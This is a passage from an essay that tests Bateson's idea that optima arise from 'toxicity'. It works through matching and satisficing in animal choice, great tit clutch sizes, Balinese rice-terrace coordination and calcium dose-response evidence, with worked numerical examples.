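Critics doubted both that the theory had content and that it was true. The main rival was *matching*, the principle that animals divide their time so that every activity brings the same average return. *Behavior, Reinforcement and Utility* cites many controlled experiments that found this result, and points out that equalizing average returns generally does not produce the best allocation, which requires equal marginal returns.

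A made-up case shows the difference. A rat has an hour to divide between two levers. Lever A gives 2 pellets a minute, however long the rat stays. Lever B gives a total of 12 times the square root of the minutes spent on it, so its returns diminish. After 36 minutes, lever B has given 72 pellets, an average of 2 a minute, so a rat that matches will spend 36 minutes there and 24 minutes at lever A, and get 120 pellets. But lever B's marginal return falls to 2 a minute after only 9 minutes. A rat that switches to A then will get 36 pellets from B and 102 from A, or 138 in all.

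Prelec (1982) argued that animals do not seem to respond to marginal returns and that the evidence therefore favoured matching. Kagel, Battalio and Green, in *Matching versus maximizing*, claimed to have found flaws in his argument and presented new data that they thought favoured maximizing. Prelec (1983), in *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory*, replied that their criticisms were unfounded and that the new data favoured neither side. The exchange was inconclusive, but the two sides could argue about evidence because they had said what the animal was supposed to be maximizing.

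Pigeons provide a clearer failure. On one common schedule, the first peck after 60 seconds brings food, and the clock restarts after each feed. Pigeons usually wait about half that time before they begin pecking, which does not delay their food. If the clock starts only at the first peck, a pigeon could still eat every 60 seconds by pecking at once and then waiting. Instead, pigeons wait about 60 seconds before the first peck, which doubles the time between feeds. A bird that always waits for half the usual interval between feeds would do this, because a 60-second wait makes the interval 120 seconds.

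If a pigeon's values must stay the same, a defender of maximization cannot explain its late meals simply by adding that it also values rest. On the original schedule, the pigeon could have rested for nearly the whole minute without delaying its food, but it rested for only half. If it valued rest enough to accept a late meal, it should have rested more when doing so caused no delay. Requiring values to stay the same does not, however, rule out every more complicated explanation.

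The journal printed further comments in 1983, including Barry Schwartz's "Behavior theory's econometric garb: The emperor's new clothes". William Powers, who modelled organisms as feedback systems, had already questioned whether maximizing was the right kind of explanation in *Maximization, or control?* (1981). His question is closer to Bateson's than the one about matching, because an animal that controls a variable may not be trying to get the most of anything.

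### Good enough

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, proposed an alternative to maximizing that he called *satisficing*. He argued that maximizing requires calculations beyond human abilities, and that most people instead consider options one at a time and take the first that reaches a set level, which he called an *aspiration level*. The Balinese village's minimum price for its animals was a satisficing rule.

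Simon's *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) describes an imaginary organism that needs only food, which lies in scattered heaps. The organism can see a few moves ahead and can make a limited number of moves before it starves. Suppose ten paths lead on from every point, the organism can see three moves ahead, and one point in 10,000 has food. Each move brings about 1,000 new points into view, so in 100 moves the organism sees about 100,000. The chance that none of them has food is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

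An organism like this can wander at random until it sees food and then go straight to it. It never has to compare one heap with another. Simon argued that it could meet several needs the same way, without weighing them on a common scale, as long as it could store enough of each thing to last between finds. This gives some support to Bateson's remark that calcium cannot replace vitamins, since the lack of substitutes need not be a problem for an animal that never has to exchange one good for another.

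Satisficing can also predict real decisions. Plattner describes a computer program that Richard Cyert and James March built from satisficing rules to simulate how one section of a department store set its prices. In three kinds of test, it predicted 88, 95 and 96 per cent of the prices. Gladwin's warning applies here too, since a close fit under steady conditions doesn't show that the program used the same rules as the staff.

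Economists can describe satisficing as optimizing once they include the cost of search. Suppose someone views flats one at a time. Quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and each viewing has a cost equivalent to 2 points of quality. If the best flat so far scores r, the chance that the next is better is (100 − r)/100, and a better flat exceeds r by (100 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from another viewing is therefore (100 − r)²/200. This equals the cost of 2 when r is 80, so the best policy is to take the first flat that scores at least 80. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 80 would behave in the same way.

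The two descriptions predict different behavior when the cost changes. If each viewing costs 8 points, the expected gain equals the cost at r = 60, so an optimizer will lower their threshold to 60, while someone with a fixed level of 80 will continue to reject flats below 80. Simon allowed aspiration levels to rise after success and fall after failure, but a person who adjusts only in that way will not respond to a higher cost if the flats on offer are the same as before.

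Another problem is that the optimizer's calculation requires knowing how good the available flats are and how much time a viewing takes. Finding this out also takes time, and an optimizer has to decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how useful the information is likely to be, which takes time to find out too, and so on. At some point the person must act on an estimate without having worked out whether a better one would have been worth the time. Even a careful optimizer therefore relies on something like satisficing at some step.

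This regress affects only a chooser who calculates. Natural selection might have given an animal the best aspiration level without any animal calculating it, and long experience might do the same for a person. The level can then still be optimal, but this defence also provides the account Simon wanted of how the chooser decides.

Some ecologists have used satisficing to explain why animals gather less food than an optimality model predicts. Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, argued that it is not a real alternative. The claim is plausible because if the ecologist sets the aspiration level at whatever the animal happened to gather, satisficing will explain any shortfall and is no better than the story about eastern bluebirds. If the level is the amount the animal needs to survive the night, then an animal that reaches it has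 also maximized its chance of surviving. Satisficing becomes a separate hypothesis only when the ecologist specifies where the level comes from and what the animal will do if it could get more with little effort.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, defend satisficing as "not merely a cheaper approximation to optimization". They point to foraging studies in which animals tend to prefer a variable food source when they expect to fall short of their needs, and a reliable one when they expect to meet them. They argue that under maximization, an unmet target does not affect how the animal values its options.

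That is true if the animal maximizes average food, but not if it maximizes its chance of survival. Suppose a bird can have 8 units of food for certain or an even chance of 4 or 12. If it needs 10 to survive, it will die if it takes the certain option and has an even chance of surviving if it gambles. If it needs only 6, it will survive if it takes the certain option, and gambling would reduce its chance to one half. A bird that maximizes its chance of survival will therefore switch to the gamble when it needs more food, as the studies report, so the switch alone is not evidence for satisficing.

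The model itself is a better example. It is a learning rule for choosing repeatedly among levers with unknown rewards. The rule scores each lever by taking its average reward so far, subtracting the aspiration level, and multiplying the result by the lever's share of all past trials. The agent then picks the lever with the highest score. Suppose the agent has pulled lever A 80 times for an average reward of 0.5, and lever B 20 times for an average of 0.4. With an aspiration level of 0.3, A scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and B scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the agent stays with A. With a level of 0.6, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.04, so the agent explores B because neither lever has met the target, even though B has the worse record.

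The agent always picks the lever with the highest score, so it does maximize something, but the score is a poor candidate for a completed objective. It depends on how often the agent has tried each lever, so two levers can swap ranks when their trial counts change, even if their average rewards stay the same. The score determines what the agent does next, but it would be odd to say that the agent is better off when the score is higher.

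Shinriki and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with eight levers and an aspiration level of 1, which no lever could be expected to reach. The agent never settled on a lever, and its losses compared with always choosing the best one kept growing. A version that lowered its level from experience lost less. They treat maximization as a special case of satisficing, because if the level lies between the rewards of the best and second-best levers, only the best is good enough. But setting the level there requires knowing roughly how much those two levers yield, which the agent is still trying to learn. They also judged every method by how far it fell short of always choosing the best lever, which is a maximizer's standard. Their results show that satisficing can be a distinct way of choosing, but not that it serves an aim no maximizer could share.

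### Three tests

Anyone who claims that an optimum is really the maximum of some completed objective should therefore be able to answer three questions:

1. Has anyone specified the objective independently of the behaviour that it is supposed to explain?
2. Does the same objective predict how the behaviour will change when conditions change?
3. Could the chooser, or someone planning on the chooser's behalf, possess the objective?

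An objective can pass one of these tests and fail another. Parker's objective for dung flies, eggs fertilized per minute, passes the first test because he measured the quantities in it separately from how long the flies mated. The values in Rachlin's theory may come entirely from an animal's choices, so the theory is weak on the first test. But if the values from one set of choices correctly predict another set, the theory passes the second test and is not empty.

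The third test matters only for some purposes. A dung fly doesn't know how many eggs it fertilizes per minute, but Parker's explanation doesn't require it to, because he was explaining why evolution produced flies that mate for about as long as they do. The test would matter if someone advised a person or a government to maximize a completed objective. That person or government would have to know enough about the objective to tell which of two options scores higher, and the regress of search costs suggests that they will often have to act before they know this.

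Stability, the quantity Bateson himself said was maximized, does badly on all three tests. He had no measure of it apart from the villagers' conduct, and nobody could use it to predict what they would do if, say, a road brought in traders and made it easier to become rich. The umpire in his thought experiment could not tell which of two changes to the rules produced more stability.

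## Optima that come from omitted costs

The giant horse is the easiest of Bateson's examples for a critic to explain. Bateson doubled the horse's dimensions, which multiplied its weight by eight but its cross-sections by only four. Each square inch of leg bone therefore carries twice the usual load, and each square inch of gullet has to pass twice as much food. Heat is a worse problem. The skin has four times the area, but the skin and the fat under it are twice as thick, so at a normal body temperature the horse loses only about twice as much heat as an ordinary one. If it produces heat in proportion to its weight, it produces eight times as much.

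Whoever wanted a bigger horse presumably wanted more pulling power, and a muscle's strength grows roughly with its cross-section. Let s be the horse's length relative to an ordinary Clydesdale's. Suppose that its strength is worth 3s² and that the burdens of its weight subtract 2s³. The net value, 3s² − 2s³, peaks at 1 when s = 1 and falls to −4 when s = 2. A breeder who considered only strength would have valued the doubled horse at 12 and the ordinary one at 3.

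The "discrepant" curves in Bateson's moral are the square and the cube. A critic would call the cube an omitted cost, but that is the same explanation as Bateson's.

Curves that rise at different rates do not always produce an optimum, because it matters which rises faster. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a water tank except the thickness of its walls, the tank holds eight times as much but needs only four times the material, so the bigger tank is better value. A large animal similarly has less surface for its volume, which helps it stay warm in cold water. Bateson noted that a harbour porpoise, three feet long with an inch of blubber, comfortably balances its heat budget in the Arctic. A whale ten times as long has 1,000 times the volume, 100 times the surface and nearly a foot of blubber, so its problem is getting rid of heat. Bateson guessed that it does this by moving blood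 through its fins and tail flukes. If he was right, the whale's best size depends on its cooling system as well as on geometry.

Some costs also appear suddenly. In the same passage, Bateson described how the number of cars can grow for years with no perceptible effect until the roads jam. A planner who knew exactly where the jam would begin could allow traffic up to that point, but one who knew only roughly would do better to stop well short of it.

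Not every organism stops growing at the size that is best for its survival. A coconut palm keeps getting taller while its trunk barely thickens, and Bateson remarked that it normally dies by toppling over. The height that kills the palm may not be too great for its fitness, if a taller palm gets more light and drops more coconuts before it falls. A critic who says that someone has omitted a cost must therefore say which objective the cost belongs to. Ornithologists spent decades on this problem when they asked how many eggs a bird should lay.

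### The great tits of Wytham Woods

In 1947, the British ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young. Parents with more nestlings have less food for each, so each is less likely to survive. Lack completed a simpler objective, the number of eggs, by adding this lower survival as a cost. Biologists could measure it by ringing nestlings and counting how many came back to breed. His proposal also left him nothing to adjust if the birds laid a different number of eggs than it predicted.

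Boyce and Perrins (1987), in *Optimizing Great Tit Clutch Size in a Fluctuating Environment*, analysed 4,489 great tit clutches laid over 24 years in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, including 603 that researchers had manipulated. The birds laid 8.53 eggs on average, but the most productive clutch size was 12. Counts of surviving young miss birds that settle outside the wood, but this would distort the comparison only if birds from large and small broods leave at different rates.

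An invented curve shows how large a missing cost would have to be to explain the gap. Suppose that a mother who lays n eggs has n(24 − n)/288 daughters that survive to breed. The best clutch is then 12 eggs, which gives her 0.5 daughters. With 8.5 eggs, she has about 0.46, less than a tenth below the maximum. Because the curve is flat near its peak, a small cost that Lack left out could move the optimum by several eggs.

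Eric Charnov and John Krebs suggested such a cost in 1974. Raising a large brood may exhaust the parents and make them less likely to survive to breed again. Charnov and Krebs argued that selection should favour the clutch that maximizes surviving young and parental survival combined. On the invented curve, a ninth egg adds about 0.024 daughters. The mother should therefore stop at eight if every egg lowers her chance of living to the next spring by slightly more than 2.4 percentage points, but lay eleven if every egg lowers it by only one point.

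Any average clutch below 12 could be fitted by choosing some value for this cost, so the proposal explained little until somebody measured the cost. Orell and Ojanen (1986), in *Relation of fitness of female Great Tits to clutch size*, listed seven field studies that supported a cost of reproduction and three that did not, and noted that many of them covered only a few years. Boyce and Perrins concluded that a cost to the parents' survival was neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the clutches at Wytham.

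A clutch may not be too large even if producing it kills the parent. Bateson pointed out that salmon inevitably die when they reproduce, yet selection has preserved this way of reproducing. Similarly, twelve eggs could be toxic, in his sense, to a mother great tit and still be best for her fitness.

In 1988, Richard Pettifor, Christopher Perrins and Robin McCleery proposed instead that each bird lays the best clutch for its own abilities and territory. Suppose that half the pairs have poor territories, where seven eggs do best, and half have rich ones, where twelve do best. The average clutch is then 9.5, and clutches of twelve produce the most young, but no pair would gain by laying a different number. In this case Lack's objective needs no extra cost, and the mistake was to look for one optimum when there are several.

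This hypothesis would be untestable if each pair's optimum were defined as whatever number of eggs it laid, because no nest could then count against it. Biologists tested it by moving nestlings between nests, so that parents had to raise more or fewer young than they had laid eggs for. Pettifor and his colleagues found that pairs did best with their original number. Pettifor (2001), in *The individual optimization of fitness*, again reported that enlarging or reducing a brood led to fewer recruits, meaning young that join the breeding population. The result for enlarged broods is more informative, since parents with fewer nestlings will often produce fewer recruits anyway.

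Tinbergen and Both, in *Is clutch size individually optimized?*, tested the idea more directly. They chose great tit broods that had hatched on the same date from clutches of different sizes, made two equal in size and kept a third as a control. If birds that lay more eggs are better parents or have more food nearby, they should do better than the others with the same number of nestlings, but Tinbergen and Both did not find this. *Clutch-Size Manipulations in Yellow-Headed Blackbirds* criticizes "frequent post-hoc appeals" to individual optimization and mentions only three studies that had supported the hypothesis's critical prediction, one of magpies and two of great tits. Evidence that birds with larger clutches are better parents would not by itself show individual optimization, because that could be true even if every bird laid too few eggs.

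Boyce and Perrins also considered the cliff-edge effect, which resembles the planner's problem with traffic. Suppose a pair can feed ten nestlings, but the whole brood starves if there are eleven. A bird that averages ten eggs, and is equally likely to lay nine, ten or eleven, raises (9 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 6.3 young on average. A bird that averages nine, and is equally likely to lay eight, nine or ten, raises (8 + 9 + 10)/3 = 9. The best average clutch size is therefore below ten, even though a clutch of ten produces the most young.

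Boyce and Perrins's preferred explanation was variation between years. Suppose birds breed once and die, in a place where good and bad years are equally common. Those that lay twelve eggs each leave 2 surviving young in a good year and 0.4 in a bad one. Those that lay nine leave 1.4 and 0.8. The averages are 1.2 and 1.1, so twelve is better by Lack's measure. But a lineage's growth compounds from year to year. After one good year and one bad one, 100 birds that lay twelve become 100 × 2 × 0.4 = 80, while 100 that lay nine become 112. After five good years and five bad ones, there are about 33 and 176. The *geometric mean*, which for two years is the square root of the product, predicts this result. It is 0.89 for the large clutch and 1.06 for the small one.

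Boyce and Perrins found that the geometric mean fitted the Wytham clutches best. This explanation adds no cost and changes only how records like Lack's are averaged, so there is little room to adjust it to fit the data. But Boyce and Perrins already knew the average clutch when they compared the candidates, and the best fit among several is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand. The calculation also suits a bird with a fixed clutch size, but great tits vary theirs. Wytham's yearly average has ranged from 7.7 to 12.1 eggs, and a bird that can partly foresee a bad spring has less need to insure against one.

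Longer-lived birds would provide a better test, because variation between years should matter less for them. Suppose that the parents in the last example survive nine years in ten and leave a tenth as many young. Over one good and one bad year, 100 birds with the large clutch become about 103 (100 × 1.10 × 0.94), and 100 with the small clutch become about 102 (100 × 1.04 × 0.98), so the large clutch now does better. If long-lived birds laid clutches as far below the most productive size as great tits do, the geometric mean could not be the general explanation.

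The great tit case partly supports the objection to Bateson, since every one of these explanations has the bird maximizing something. But to complete the objective, biologists had to find the missing cost and also decide whose success to count, how to combine good years with bad, and how accurately a bird controls how many eggs it lays. Perrins co-authored two of the rival explanations.

### Rice, water and pests in Bali

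Bateson used Bali as his example of a society that does not push any simple variable to its limit. The island's rice terraces let us ask whether such restraint means giving something up. Farmers there share river water and need the most at the start of a crop, when dry fields have to soak. Galesic describes the resulting dilemma in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up*. If all the farmers plant at once, water may run short, especially far from the source, but the fields also lie fallow together, which starves the pests. If they plant at different times, pests can always move on to a field with young rice.

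*Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) puts pest losses at about 1 per cent after synchronized harvests and more than 50 per cent under continual cropping. The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing had studied how the farmers coordinate through local associations called *subaks*. Groups of subaks share water temples. Below one weir on the Petanu river, for example, ten subaks farm 350 hectares, and their representatives meet at a temple once a year to agree on a cropping pattern.

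In the 1970s, the government, on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, ordered farmers to plant new high-yielding rice two or three times a year, regardless of the temples' schedule. By 1977, farmers were growing it on 70 per cent of the terraces in southern Bali. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) reports that harvests rose at first, but that within two years agricultural workers were describing explosions of pests and chaos in water sharing. Farmers adopted a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, but a virus attacked it. The next variety resisted the virus but succumbed to a fungus. According to Lansing and Miller, some areas lost nearly their whole crop. Harvests began to recover only when farmers went back to planting together.

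The planners' mistake can be reproduced with their critics' figures. If each crop would yield 1 unit without pests, two synchronized crops a year, each with a 1 per cent loss, yield 1.98. Three crops yield more if pests take less than 34 per cent, but only 1.5 if pests take 50 per cent. The early harvests would have seemed to confirm the policy while the pests were still multiplying. The number of crops per year has an optimum here because of a cost that takes several seasons to appear.

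It is less certain that the missing fallow caused the whole disaster. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, endorsed the anthropologist Andrew Vayda's charge that Lansing had excluded other explanations from the start. She also listed as disputed the idea that the temples' purpose was pest control. Insecticides are another possible cause, because they kill the insects that eat the pests. Lansing accepted that they do, but reported that in surveys from the 1990s, subaks that synchronized their fallows had fewer pests of every kind. The same programme introduced new rice, chemicals and new planting dates, so it is impossible to tell from the collapse how much each contributed. The recovery is better evidence for Lansing, provided the farmers did not also change their chemicals at that time.

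Synchronized planting may itself have an optimum. Ecologists in Java found that it controlled pests well over areas of 10 to 100 hectares with short fallows. It worked rather badly over thousands of hectares after long fallows, probably because the pests' natural enemies recovered too late.

### Two farmers and a nuisance worth having

Planting at the same time also raises a problem of fairness, because the upstream farmer takes water first. Lansing and Miller analysed this with a game between one upstream and one downstream farmer, each of whom can plant on either of two dates. A full harvest is worth 1. If both plant on the same date, the downstream farmer loses δ to water shortage. If they plant on different dates, each loses ρ to pests.

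Let δ be 0.4 and ρ be 0.3. Planting at the same time would give the upstream farmer 1 and the downstream farmer 0.6, for a total of 1.6. But the downstream farmer would rather plant at a different time and get 0.7, while the upstream farmer always wants to match dates. In the only equilibrium, both choose their dates at random and get 0.85 and 0.65 on average, for a total of 1.5. If worse pests raise ρ to 0.5, both farmers are willing to plant at the same time, and the total rises to 1.6.

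In this game, more pest damage produces more rice, so the effect of something harmful can also fail to be monotone. But total harvest is only one possible objective, and the downstream farmer's share has fallen from 0.65 to 0.6. Lansing and colleagues blur this difference in their 2017 restatement of the game, where they write that both farmers gain from planting together whenever ρ is more than half of δ. That is the condition for a larger total, but the downstream farmer gains only if ρ is greater than δ.

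Farmers' worries fit the game fairly well. Lansing and Miller found that when 150 farmers in ten subaks were asked whether pests or water shortages were worse, those in the middle and lower parts of a subak worried almost entirely about water, while those at the top worried about both. Videotapes of monthly meetings between subaks are more informative because they show what happened when conditions changed. Subaks synchronized their planting more in years with many pests and less in years with little rain. This would be expected if they were balancing the two costs, and surprising if they were only following a ritual calendar.

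### How close the terraces came to a maximum

In 1993, Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer published a computer model of 172 subaks on two rivers. It simulated rainfall, river flow, rice growth and the spread of pests. After each simulated year, every subak compared its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and, if any had done better, copied the cropping pattern of the best one. Within ten simulated years, the subaks settled into a stable pattern that resembled the real temple system. The average harvest rose, and harvests became nearly equal across subaks. The model's predictions for two harvests in 1989 had a correlation of about 0.90 with the actual yields.

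The Santa Fe Institute, where Lansing is an external professor, overstates the result when it says the temple networks were shown to have "had maximized rice yields". As Lansing and Miller explain, the simulation stops when each subak reaches a local optimum. At that point no subak can improve its harvest by copying a neighbour, but a better arrangement might still be possible if many subaks changed at once. The correlation shows that the model predicted which subaks would have good harvests, but not that those harvests were near the highest possible.

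The 2017 model is simple enough to check the claim by hand. Lansing and colleagues placed farms on a grid of 100 by 100 and gave each one of four planting schedules at random. A farm's harvest is

5 − a/(0.1 + p) − bw

where p is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule and w is the share of all farms on it. The first subtraction is the loss to pests and the second is the loss from lack of water. In one of their simulations, a is 0.5 and b is 9.6. At the random start, p and w are both about a quarter, so the average harvest is about 5 − 1.43 − 2.4 = 1.17. If every farm chose the same schedule, the formula would give −5.05, which no real field can produce but which shows how bad the shortage of water would be.

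The average harvest has a ceiling of about 2.15, which farms would reach if the four schedules stayed equally common and every farm had only matching neighbours. The two conditions cannot both hold everywhere, since blocks with different schedules have to meet somewhere. In the simulation, the farms quickly form irregular patches of many sizes, and average harvests climb steeply. But a farm on the edge of a patch, with only half its neighbours on the same schedule, loses 0.83 to pests instead of 0.45. Four large blocks would have fewer edges and so a slightly higher total harvest. The model drifts into that arrangement after thousands of cycles if water stress is a little below the critical level. Lansing and colleagues write that the total harvest is maximized, which should be taken to mean that it comes near the maximum.

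They compared these patches with satellite images of six rice-growing regions and found a close match in how patch sizes vary and in how similarity between fields declines with distance. But the match appears when b is about 20 times a, and they identified that ratio by comparing the model with the images. The agreement would be much stronger evidence if they had measured pest and water losses in the fields and found a ratio of 20. The critical ratio also changes with the constant 0.1, falling to 14 if the constant is 0.2 and rising to 24 if it is 0.05. The images show when farmers planted but don't measure how much rice they harvested.

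A system that Bateson would have called steady may well have produced close to a maximum harvest, but the evidence for this comes mostly from models in which the farmers already prefer bigger harvests. Bateson had suggested that the Balinese maximize stability, but nobody in the 2017 model tries to. Stefan Thurner, one of its authors, described stability in a 2017 press release from the research institute IIASA as the outcome of a simple process that needs no planning.

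Lansing and colleagues also ran a version of the model in which farmers ignored the harvests and copied whatever most of their neighbours were doing. Average yields rose about as fast as when farmers compared yields. Copying a random neighbour worked less well. A high total harvest is therefore poor evidence of what farmers want, since it can arise whether they compare yields or merely conform.

### A prediction about costs

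If every optimum were like the horse's, Bateson and his critics would disagree only about words. His claim would still predict that every good an organism takes in or undergoes has some cost that a simple account leaves out, and that with enough of the good, this cost outweighs the benefit.

It is reasonable to expect this of organisms, because a body has limited volume and food, and an hour spent on one activity is not available for another. But it is not logically necessary, as the water tank shows. The prediction holds only where costs eventually rise faster than benefits.

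The word "eventually" also makes the prediction hard to refute. If the burdens of weight were a tenth as large, the horse's net value would be 3s² − 0.2s³, and its best length would be ten times a Clydesdale's. A biologist who tested horses up to five times the usual length would find that bigger was always better, and a follower of Bateson could reply that the biologist had not tested large enough horses. To make the prediction testable, Bateson would have needed to claim that net value starts to fall within the range that organisms actually meet. That is plausible for temperature and many parts of a diet, but he did not argue for it case by case.

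Expecting a hidden cost can also mislead. It was reasonable to guess that great tits at Wytham lay small clutches because larger ones would exhaust the parents, but Boyce and Perrins concluded from their analysis that the cost to parents was not what kept clutches small. A biologist convinced that a cost was missing might have kept looking for it and never tried a different way of averaging across years.

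The prediction is more useful as a warning to people who must act on an incomplete objective. Officials in Bali knew what the new rice could yield but not what pests would do without a fallow. They could not have calculated the best number of crops from Bateson's rule, but it would have given them a reason to try continuous cropping in one valley first and wait several seasons before judging the result. Someone who believes every optimum is a maximum could give the same advice.

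## Optima that come from satiation

A household saving for a ceremony may stop because it has saved enough. In southern Bali, by contrast, pests and water determine the best number of rice crops, and having enough rice for the family did not lead any farmer to stop planting.

Bateson's phrase "enough is better than a feast" implies that a feast does harm. The usual English proverb, that enough is *as good as* a feast, implies only that a feast adds nothing. People also use such phrases loosely to mean that a feast adds something, but less than its size would suggest. Each reading describes a different curve of benefit against amount, and only Bateson's has a single best amount.

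### Rising, levelling off and turning down

| Amount of the good, x | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising ever more slowly: 8√x | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Levelling off: 4x up to x = 4, then 16 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Turning down: 8x − x² | 0 | 7 | 16 | −9 | −128 |

All three curves give a value of 16 at 4 units. The rising curve has no optimum because more is always better, so 16 units are better than 9. On the curve that levels off, 4 units is the smallest amount that is enough, but any larger amount is just as good. Only the curve that turns down has a single best amount when the good is free.

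A price can hide these differences. If each unit costs 2 units of value, someone with the rising curve will take 4, because 8√x − 2x is highest there. Someone whose curve levels off will also take 4, since each unit up to the fourth is worth 4 and the next is worth nothing. An observer might conclude that both have had enough. But if the price falls to 1, the person with the rising curve will take 16, while the other will still take 4. The person whose curve turns down will take 3 at the higher price, 3.5 at the lower one, and 4 only when the good is free.

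The way to find out whether people are sated is to see how much they take when taking more requires no money, time or effort. This is hard to do outside a laboratory, because even a free good takes time to collect.

### Bliss points and free disposal

Economists accept that total utility can fall as consumption rises. Van Fleet, in *Utility, Maximizing, and the Satisficing Concept*, presents a curve that turns down as the usual curve of total utility, and a rational person stops at the top. Economists call the top a *bliss point*, an amount, or a combination of amounts of several goods, that the consumer likes at least as much as any other. Stopping on a plateau at the top is not satisficing in Simon's sense, since a satisficer may pass up something better and no other amount is better than one on the plateau.

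Consumer theory usually rules out bliss points by making one of two assumptions. The stronger is that more of every good is always better, which rules out both satiation and toxicity. The weaker, *local non-satiation*, requires only that any combination of goods has a better one close by, so it still allows considerable toxicity. Someone with nine units of the good whose benefit turns down would be better off with slightly fewer, so a better combination is close by. The assumption fails only when the person is at the peak and would not like a little more of anything else.

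Economists make this assumption partly because it ensures that people spend their whole budget. Without it, goods can go to waste in a market even though everyone in it maximizes. Suppose one person owns ten loaves and can use only four, while a neighbour has nothing to offer in exchange. The owner is indifferent between keeping the other six and giving them away, so may well keep them. Nobody can do better by trading, yet the six loaves could feed the neighbour at no loss to the owner.

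Another assumption that bears directly on Bateson is *free disposal*, which means that people can throw away any surplus at no cost. An owner of nine units can then use 4 and discard 5, so owning nine is worth 16 instead of −9. In general, the value of owning x becomes the highest value available from any amount up to x. This removes the harm from excess, so in the table the values of the good that turns down become 0, 7, 16, 16 and 16, reaching a plateau instead of falling.

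Bateson's toxicity therefore arises only with goods that an organism cannot refuse or discard, or whose excess it fails to notice. Some of his examples meet this condition better than others. A diner can leave food on the plate, and a patient can stop seeing the psychotherapist, but a lizard can get out of the sun only if there is shade, and neither spouse can discard the quarrels that the other starts.

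British infants may have been getting too much vitamin D in the 1950s, when manufacturers were adding it liberally to foods. According to the Institute of Medicine, an infant on a typical diet of milk, cereal and cod liver oil was taking in an estimated 4,000 international units a day, and paediatricians saw unusually many infants with too much calcium in their blood. Reports fell from 7.2 cases a month to 3.0 after new guidelines on fortification, though nobody established the cause with certainty. Infants can refuse food when they are full, but they can't refuse the added vitamin D separately.

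Disposal may also be possible but reduce value. If discarding each unit subtracts 1 from the total, an owner of nine does best to keep 4.5, which leaves a value of 11.25. The excess then does some harm, though much less than if the owner had to consume it all. The body's handling of calcium is an example of this intermediate case.

### How much calcium is too much

The United States and Canada recommend 1,000 milligrams of calcium a day for adults up to 50, with an upper limit of 2,500. For women over 50, they recommend 1,200 with a limit of 2,000, so the range is fairly narrow. Britain recommends only 700 for adults.

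With too little calcium, children build less bone and adults may lose it. The benefit of more calcium seems to level off, however. *Chronic kidney disease mineral bone disorder in childhood and young adulthood* describes a review of balance studies, which compare calcium intake with excretion, in 519 healthy people. The amount retained stopped rising above an intake of 1,480 milligrams a day at ages 9 to 17 and 957 at ages 18 to 30. *Risk of High Dietary Calcium for Arterial Calcification in Older Adults* calls calcium a "threshold nutrient" because adults who take more than the recommended amount gain little or no bone density. It estimates that some adults need only 400 to 500 milligrams, since people used to a low intake absorb a larger share.

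*Influence of Dietary Calcium Intake on Skeletal Health and Body Composition* reports that recent meta-analyses consistently conclude that calcium supplements do not prevent fractures in people living at home. This is also what we would expect from a plateau if most people in those trials already got enough calcium from food.

The evidence of harm comes mainly from one large trial, the Women's Health Initiative. It gave about half of its 36,000 postmenopausal women 1,000 milligrams of calcium a day with vitamin D, and the other half a placebo. The supplement raised average daily calcium intake from about 1,100 milligrams to 2,100. In the supplement group 449 women reported kidney stones, compared with 381 in the placebo group. The increase in risk was 17 per cent, or roughly four extra women per thousand over the trial.

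A trial that compares two intakes cannot show the shape of a curve, so the value of calcium might have begun to fall at 1,200 milligrams or at 2,000. The Institute of Medicine said it had too little data to estimate how risk changes with dose, and it set the limit for younger adults midway between 2,000 for older people and 3,000 for adolescents. It also reported observational studies in which people who got more calcium from food had fewer kidney stones. Calcium eaten with a meal binds oxalate, a substance that helps stones form, and keeps the body from absorbing the oxalate. A tablet taken between meals is less likely to do this. Calcium from food and calcium from supplements may therefore be two variables with different curves, and the Institute thought it difficult, if not impossible, to take in too much from food alone.

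The best evidence for a peak comes from studies of mortality. *Dietary calcium intake and mortality risk from cardiovascular disease and all causes* combined 11 studies that followed 757,304 people in total. Deaths from cardiovascular disease were lowest at about 800 milligrams a day and rose gradually on either side. But deaths from all causes fell until about 900 milligrams and then levelled off. Whether the same data show a peak or a plateau therefore depends on which deaths the objective function counts. Bateson was writing about what is good for the organism as a whole, so deaths from all causes are the better measure, and they favour the plateau.

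Neither result is secure, because people who eat more calcium differ from others in many ways. *Calcium intake, calcium supplementation and cardiovascular disease and mortality* followed a group in Norfolk, England, for over twenty years. It found a U-shaped relation between calcium intake and strokes, but no relation with cardiovascular disease as a whole. Mortality seemed lower among people who consumed 771 to 926 milligrams or 1,074 to 1,254 milligrams than among those below 770, but the study reported no such benefit for people in between. That gap has no obvious biological reason and is more likely due to chance.

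On this evidence, the benefit of calcium stays level over a wide range of intakes and then probably declines gently at intakes few people reach without tablets. This pattern fits the ordinary proverb better than Bateson's version.

### Whether money has a bliss point

Bateson left open whether money becomes toxic to its owners. Many studies now bear on this question, but most compare richer people with poorer ones instead of tracking what happens when someone gets more money.

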